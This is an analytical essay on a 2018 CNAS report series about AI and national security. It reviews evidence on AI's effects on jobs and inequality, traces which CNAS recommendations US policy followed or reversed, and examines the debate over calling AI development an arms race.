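Young workers do now seem to be losing ground, though mostly in office jobs. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) analysed American payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, an update of their 2025 study. They ranked occupations by how far AI could take over their tasks. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell about 11 percent in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and rose about 10 percent in the others. Young people's employment in the exposed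 occupations is therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). Experienced workers show no comparable gap. The gap came mainly from reduced hiring, with little sign of extra dismissals.

It is unclear how much of the gap AI caused. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) point out in *No Widespread Displacement* that the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked and is concentrated where people use AI to automate tasks. But some of the gap appeared before ChatGPT, it shrinks when they account for education, and national surveys show a smaller one.

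Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard's *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025) linked Danish workers' use of chatbots to official records and found effects on earnings and hours close to zero. This need not contradict the payroll study, because an average over all workers can hide a fall among people in their early twenties. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found no economy-wide loss of jobs. Total employment in their sample rose about 6 percent, and employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations rose about 4 percent.

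In November 2026, the Burning Glass Institute, which studies labour markets, and the non-profit RAISE US extended the 2005–2019 trend in American white-collar employment and found 1.5 million fewer jobs than it predicts (Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). The size of that shortfall depends on treating the old trend as normal. The actual decline is a firmer figure. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 jobs since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million. The researchers say that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap.

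CNAS expected automation to make education more valuable. For now, automation seems to be putting the most pressure on jobs graduates usually take. According to the Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026*, about 63 percent of employed graduates aged 22 to 27 work in professional, managerial, business or financial occupations, compared with 17 percent of non-graduates the same age. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI is especially good at applying knowledge from textbooks and written procedures, and weaker at what people learn through practice.

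If they are right, the July report's "silver lining", that young people have the most time to study and adapt, is less reassuring. The authors worried that students would lose the entry-level jobs that pay for college. Graduates now also risk missing the first job that would give them experience. In generational dislocation, newly trained workers replace those with outdated skills, but at present experienced workers are keeping their jobs and the newly trained are struggling to find work.

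### Who receives the gains?

The rising inequality scenario is based on a labour-light economy, in which capital and machines produce growth and workers gain little. CNAS took the term from Andrew McAfee and Erik Brynjolfsson, who later co-authored the payroll study. The clearest sign of such an economy would be a falling labour share. *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that employee pay and benefits made up 49.6 percent of American gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026. The year is on course to be the first below half since records began in 1929. The 60 percent that Korinek and colleagues start from is a different measure. The fall fits the scenario, but the labour share had been declining for decades before ChatGPT, so AI can explain only part of it.

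Evidence on wages conflicts. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a paper from the investment firm Apollo, compared 321 occupations. It found that after 2023, real wage growth fell by 6.7 percent in occupations with heavy AI use, and by more among the lowest earners, but it found no detectable effect on employment. The payroll study instead found fewer young workers and little change in base pay. Low-paid Americans had also received unusually large raises after the pandemic, so their wage growth might have slowed even without AI.

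CNAS discussed one remedy at some length, a universal basic income, which would give everyone enough money to live on. The authors asked who would pay for it and whether it would discourage work and innovation. They described the proposal inconsistently, first as income for everyone and then as an offer to people displaced by automation, a much cheaper program.

*The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Eva Vivalt and colleagues, 2024) compared 1,000 low-income Americans who received $1,000 a month for three years with 2,000 who received $50. The larger payment reduced work modestly, by a little over an hour a week. This is only partial evidence, because the recipients lived in an economy with plenty of jobs and knew the payments would end. Gene Sperling, an economic adviser to three presidents, prefers to spend the gains from AI on creating jobs in care, education and public services.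 He argues that a tight job market gives workers bargaining power, which a cash payment alone would not.

"Fall behind" is hard to assess this early, since slow adoption would take years to affect national growth. It also omits the danger that a country could use AI widely and still fall behind the countries that own it. In "Transformation Economy", a Government Office for Science scenario, AI spreads rapidly, but the profits go largely overseas and Britain becomes more dependent on the United States.

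### The resource curse and the "intelligence curse"

The resource curse is the least developed of the six scenarios. CNAS compared AI wealth to oil or mineral wealth and warned that even a basic income might fail to produce well-being, but did not explain why. *Does Income Affect Health?* (Sarah Miller and colleagues, 2024) gives the warning some support. It found that the same $1,000 payments reduced stress at first, but the improvement did not last.

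Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, offer a political mechanism. A government that depends on taxes from its people's work has a reason to keep them educated, healthy and reasonably content, while one that depends on oil revenue can neglect them and still pay its bills. If AI does most of the work, governments and companies will draw their income from chips, power stations and models, and will have less reason to invest in people. Political scientists, notably Terry Lynn Karl (1997) in *The Paradox of Plenty*, had long made this argument about oil states, so the similar name is no evidence that Drago and Laine took the idea from CNAS.

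CNAS asked whether a basic income would make people happy, while Drago and Laine's argument raises the question of why a government would keep paying citizens whose work it no longer needed. In a democracy, the reason is that they vote. But *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) explores a "tail risk" in which human-level AI concentrates the economy so severely that democratic institutions break as well.

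A fair objection to the comparison with oil is that an oilfield keeps its value with little effort, whereas an AI company must keep spending to stay ahead of its rivals, and competition may pass much of the benefit to customers. This weakens the case for permanent fortunes. It does less to answer the worry about governments' incentives, because a government could tax a competitive AI industry and still have little need of its people's labour. For now, governments depend heavily on workers, since about half of American income still goes to employees.

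### From automation to war

The July report describes four steps from automation to war: worker displacement, nationalism, blame of other countries, and conflict. The evidence is weaker for the later steps.

Machines can displace workers. CNAS cited Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, who estimated that each additional industrial robot in a local labour market eliminated 6.2 jobs. In the payroll data, job losses from AI have so far been limited mainly to young people in exposed occupations.

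There is good evidence that robots have affected voting. Frey, Thor Berger and Chinchih Chen (2018), in *Political Machinery*, found that support for Donald Trump in 2016 was higher where robots had spread more. They estimated that Hillary Clinton would have won Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin if robot use had not grown in the years before the election. Massimo Anelli, Italo Colantone and Piero Stanig (2021), in *Individual Vulnerability to Industrial Robot Adoption Increases Support for the Radical Right*, found a similar effect in 13 western European countries. But both studies are about industrial robots, which mostly affect factory workers, and young graduates who cannot find office work may well vote differently.

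CNAS had noticed that voters blamed immigration, outsourcing and trade for losses that automation had partly caused. Nicole Wu's *Misattributed Blame?* (2022) found survey evidence for this. Americans in jobs at higher risk of automation were more likely to oppose free trade and favour limits on immigration. It is less clear that voters would make the same mistake with AI, which is much more visible than a robot in a distant factory. In the British "Slow Burn" scenario, populist parties campaign against AI itself.

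The step from resentment to war has the least support. CNAS wrote that unstable employment had led to turmoil, coups and virulent nationalism in the past, but gave no example of automation leading to a war between states. Studies of whether governments start conflicts to distract from trouble at home have had mixed results. Even if each of the four steps had an independent 50% chance of happening, the whole chain would have only about a 6% chance. Unrest or authoritarian rule at home requires fewer steps, and it is closer to what worries Gina Raimondo, the former commerce secretary who co-founded RAISE US. She told the Associated Press that unemployment on the scale she fears "could destabilize our country and our democracy" (Boak, 2026, *AI is plowing through the workplace*).

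## What did it recommend, and what influence can be shown?

The July report contains very little advice. CNAS published its full recommendations two weeks later in the competition paper, and American policy has since followed several, wavered on others and gone against one. There is little evidence that CNAS caused these changes. Some were already under way in July 2018, and the clearest connection between the series and later policy is a few people who worked on both.

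### The recommendations

CNAS's July report gave its advice in one paragraph halfway through and one sentence at the end. The paragraph called for a government-wide effort to bring AI tools into federal work quickly. It also said agencies should make those tools safe and hard to manipulate, and have "red teams" test them by playing the attacker before deployment. The closing sentence called for a national strategy. The report also discussed a basic income and the cost of college, but made no formal recommendation on either.

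The competition paper repeats these points, partly word for word, in a list with eleven headings.

| Heading | Advice to the US government |
|---|---|
| Strategy | Adopt a national AI strategy |
| Research and development | Update the 2016 research plan and write one for national security |
| Funding | Pay for security research that companies are unlikely to fund |
| Acquisitions | Bring AI tools into government faster, building on efforts such as Project Maven |
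| Safety | Invest in robust, explainable systems and test them with red teams |
| Metrics | Track AI progress and its spread around the world |
| Education | Train more scientists, engineers and coders, and prepare workers for automation |
| Immigration | Encourage the best AI researchers to come and stay |
| Data | Write data rules that balance privacy against competitiveness |
| Competition | Protect intellectual property, restrict sensitive exports and reform the screening of foreign investment |
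| Norms | Lead allies in developing principles for the safe use of AI in national security |

CNAS set no amounts or deadlines for its 2018 recommendations and did not rank them, so almost any later government could claim to have followed most of them. Its 2019 blueprint, *The American AI Century*, was more specific and called for federal AI research spending of $25 billion a year by 2025. Martijn Rasser wrote it with Horowitz, Scharre and three others.

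### What became of five of them

**National strategy.** The United States has adopted several AI strategies. In February 2019 President Trump signed an executive order announcing the American AI Initiative. But in July 2020 Rasser, of CNAS, described Congress's work on AI as "very much piecemeal still", in an article republished by the Office of Rep. Robin Kelly (*As Congress pushes ‘piecemeal’ AI bills, two lawmakers press for cohesive strategy*, 2020). A law that took effect in January 2021 created a White House office to coordinate AI policy. President Biden issued a much broader executive order in October 2023. Trump revoked it on returning to office in January 2025 and published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan* that July.

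So policy followed the advice, but no strategy lasted long. CNAS had written that a strategy would at least be "a symbol of U.S. commitment to AI innovation", and every version has been that. The report's better argument was that agencies needed coordination to put AI to use, and coordination is harder when each president discards the last one's plan.

The government has made some progress on safety testing, but unevenly. In August 2020 the Pentagon awarded Deloitte a $106 million contract to build a shared platform for testing and fielding AI, according to the November 2020 edition of the Congressional Research Service report on AI and national security. Biden's 2023 order required developers of the largest models to give the government the results of their red-team tests, and his administration set up an AI Safety Institute. Trump ended the reporting requirement when he revoked the order.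 The institute continues as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, with more emphasis on national security. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the staff of the Pentagon's independent weapons-testing office by about half, which appears to conflict with the CNAS report's advice.

CNAS had in mind tools that the government itself would deploy. Much of the later effort has gone into testing companies' general-purpose models, as Britain's AI Security Institute did with OpenAI's in 2026. CNAS did not ask for such testing, probably because it assumed narrow AI.

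**Immigration** is the clearest reversal. In June 2020 Trump suspended the entry of many skilled workers on temporary visas. The House voted in 2022 to exempt foreign science PhDs from the limits on green cards, but the final law omitted the exemption. In September 2025 Trump imposed a $100,000 fee, initially for a year, on many new petitions for H-1B visas, the main route for skilled workers. CNAS reported in 2018 that new PhDs in AI could often earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year. A large company paying those salaries can afford the fee far more easily than a start-up or a university can.

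**Exports and investment.** Policy went well beyond the advice, then partly retreated. In August 2018 a new law widened the powers of the committee that screens foreign investment. Chinese investors had put an estimated $1.3 billion into American AI companies between 2010 and 2017, and the Congressional Research Service noted early signs that such investment fell after the reform. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. The competition paper had recommended restricting "sensitive technologies" without naming chips, though it did explain that training an AI system takes far more hardware than running it.

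In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers in return for a share of the revenue. CNAS reports that the Commerce Department has since tightened controls on remote access, through which Chinese companies can use advanced chips without importing them. It did so in an interim rule issued on 16 November.

The United States led for a while in setting norms for military AI. It adopted the OECD's principles for trustworthy AI in 2019, and in February 2023 it launched a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, which more than 50 countries endorsed. In November 2024 Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. But at an international summit on military AI in February 2026, neither the United States nor China signed the joint declaration.

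Talks on a binding treaty have made less progress. The Congressional Research Service counted about 25 countries calling for a ban on fully autonomous weapons in January 2019 and about 30 in November 2020. The United States held that existing humanitarian law was enough. CNAS had recommended principles developed with like-minded allies, not a treaty, so the 2023 declaration is close to what it asked for.

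### Why the order of events proves little

The competition paper came out on 25 July 2018, and within three weeks Trump had signed a defence law that created a National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence and reformed investment screening. This timing is weak evidence of CNAS's influence, because Congress was already working on both measures. The competition paper reports that Representative Elise Stefanik had already introduced a bill for such a commission. A House committee's summary of the final defence law, which the Congressional Research Service cites on investment screening, is dated 25 July, so Congress had finished negotiating that reform by the day CNAS recommended it.

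The Pentagon set up its Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, which coordinated the military's AI projects, on 27 June, two weeks before the July report recommended a government-wide effort. The center is therefore not evidence that the government adopted the recommendation.

Many people were already calling for a national strategy. Cohen (2017), in *US risks losing artificial intelligence arms race to China and Russia*, reported Work's warning of another "Sputnik moment", a shock like the Soviet satellite launch of 1957. Route Fifty's *Wanted* (2018) reported experts' calls for a strategy in April, and in June Axios' *Dysfunctional U.S. needs "Sputnik moment" on future tech* (2018) covered an Atlantic Council report with a similar message. Other governments were publishing plans too, and at least two dozen countries had one by July 2019, according to Scharre (2019) in *Military Applications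 of Artificial Intelligence*. Washington would very likely have produced some kind of AI strategy without the CNAS series.

The series may still have helped officials who already wanted a strategy to argue for one. Showing that it changed a decision would require more direct evidence, such as an official's testimony, a citation or borrowed wording.

### Press and citations

The July report got press attention. CNAS gave it first to Axios, whose story, *The U.S. is unprepared for the AI future*, opened with the "end of truth" and called deepfakes the biggest coming danger. Axios mentioned automation and unrest in one sentence but left out the six economic scenarios. It also described AI development in general as an arms race that the cleverest and best-funded side would win, whereas the July report had used "arms race" to refer to forgery and its detection.

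Citations are a better test of influence, because someone who cites a work has at least chosen to use it. The Congressional Research Service's report on AI and national security, written for members of Congress, covers many of the same topics as the CNAS series. Neither the January 2019 edition, with 241 notes, nor the November 2020 edition, with 262, cites the July report or the competition paper. The January 2019 edition's source for the demand for a national strategy is Defense One's *U.S. Needs a National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence, Lawmakers and Experts Say* (2018), an account of a panel discussion held the same week CNAS published the July report.

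Analysts at the Congressional Research Service knew CNAS well. They cited Elsa Kania's 2017 study of China's military AI many times, along with several older papers by Scharre, whom they had interviewed in September 2017. The 2020 edition also cites a guide to AI that Allen wrote for the Pentagon. The omission may have occurred because the first edition came out in April 2018, before the series, and later editors updated it instead of starting again. Even so, it is evidence that the July report did not become a standard reference in Congress.

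Anyone counting citations elsewhere should check each one, because Horowitz, Kahn and Ruhl later published a different work under the same title, "Artificial Intelligence and International Security", in *Policy Roundtable*.

### The people

The best case for influence starts with Work and Moore, who co-chaired the CNAS task force. In the preface to the June primer, Work wrote that it "provides the intellectual vector" for the task force, according to CNAS (2018). Both men then became members of the new 15-member National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), with Work as vice chair under Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google's parent company. The commission's final report, published in March 2021, had 16 main chapters and included draft laws and executive orders. In their letter, Schmidt and Work wrote that America was ["not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era"](NSCAI).

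Some of the commission's ideas clearly differ from those in the CNAS series. The competition paper cites Work and Schmidt themselves for comparing AI leadership to the race to the moon. NSCAI's *Final Report* rejects that comparison, along with the analogy between AI and electricity on which CNAS had based much of its case. The commissioners had spent two years on the subject and consulted hundreds of people, so CNAS was at most one source among many. Work had also held his main views for years. As deputy defence secretary, he set up Project Maven in April 2017, so he may have influenced the CNAS papers more than they influenced him.

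Allen and Horowitz, who co-wrote the July report, both took jobs at the Pentagon. Allen became director of strategy and policy at the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. Horowitz directed the Emerging Capabilities Policy Office, and worked on the 2023 revision of the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons and on the declaration about military AI launched the same year. In doing so, Horowitz helped carry out the report's recommendation on norms. This is good evidence of Horowitz's influence but much weaker evidence of the report's, since Horowitz had worked on autonomous weapons long before 2018 and would have brought that expertise to the job anyway.

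### From six elements of power to four

CNAS's ideas also lasted in its authors' own work. The competition paper proposed six possible elements of national power in AI:

- large quantities of the right data
- a pool of skilled people
- computing resources
- organisations that are ready to adopt AI
- cooperation between government and companies
- a willingness to act, even where privacy or other values argue for restraint

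Scharre's 2023 book *Four Battlegrounds* lists four resources: data, computing power, talent and institutions. The first three come directly from the CNAS list. "Institutions" covers adoption and most of what CNAS said about public-private cooperation. The book doesn't list willingness to act separately, perhaps because it is more a choice about how to use resources than a resource itself.

The book also gives much more weight to computing hardware. A few companies in a few countries make the most advanced chips and the machines that produce them, so the United States and its allies can deny them to a rival. Data is much harder to withhold. The competition paper had already noted that data is less interchangeable than oil, and that phone records are useless for training a system to read satellite images, but it did not identify chip manufacturing as a point of control. The book came out after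 the 2022 export restrictions, so it cannot have inspired them.

### Is it a race?

Scharre told Axios in July 2018: "We're in a race and we need to compete to stay ahead." The competition paper has similar language. Its authors wrote that the stakes in the race for AI leadership were high, and worried that America's Sputnik moment might come too late. (They misremembered the original, describing it as the launch of a person into space in 1958. Sputnik carried nobody and flew in 1957.)

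Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh had already made the main objection in February 2018, in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*. They argued that talk of a race can do harm even if nobody is racing, because it makes rivals seem like enemies and discourages careful discussion of what AI should be for. If governments and companies believe the talk, they may start a real race and neglect safety to win it. Some journalists were also sceptical. The Intercept (2019) mocked the assumption that telling a country it is "ceding" something to a foreign power is enough to alarm it.

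CNAS recognized this danger. The competition paper warns of a "race to the bottom in AI safety", in which countries neglect reliability to be first, and says this becomes more likely as competition intensifies. But only two of its eleven headings, safety and norms, deal directly with the problem, so a hurried official could easily have remembered the point about competition and missed the warning about safety.

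It is hard to say how much harm race language does. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh argued plausibly that it is harmful but did not measure its effect. Companies also have strong commercial reasons to hurry, and the competition paper notes that they would probably build the key technologies anyway. Race language probably matters more for governments, which decide how much testing to require and whether to talk to rivals.

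Horowitz and Scharre, who co-wrote the report, shifted in their views on the "arms race" label. In September 2018 Horowitz predicted "many AI arms races" in *The Algorithms of August*, republished by CNAS, but denied that the main contest would be a military face-off between the United States and China. Scharre wrote in Foreign Affairs in 2019 that a country falling behind was less of a danger than the perception of a race leading everyone to deploy unsafe systems. This is close to Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument, and difficult to reconcile with Scharre's remark to Axios. Scharre's *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) argued that military AI did not meet the usual definition of an arms race, in which rivals increase their arms spending unusually fast. Spending on AI was still a small part of defence budgets. The article kept the warning that competition could lead militaries to cut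 corners on safety.

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, raises a different objection, that countries may be wrong to focus on inventing first. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that countries gain most from a general-purpose technology by spreading it through their whole economy, which takes decades and many ordinary engineers. Germany led in important parts of the chemical industry in the late 19th century, for example, but the United States became the leading economy because it spread machine tools and mass-production methods more widely.

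The competition paper is closer to Ding's view than its race language suggests. It noted that Britain invented the aircraft carrier but used it mainly to spot targets for battleships, while the United States and Japan recognised it as a floating airfield. The paper argued that history favours countries that learn to use a technology over those that invent it. It differs from Ding in emphasising leading researchers and first-mover advantages. If Ding is right, the paper's advice on trade schools and training coders, which attracted little notice, deserved more attention than its advice on recruiting top talent. However, Ding's historical evidence comes from only three industrial revolutions, none of which involved a technology that could do some of the engineers' work itself.
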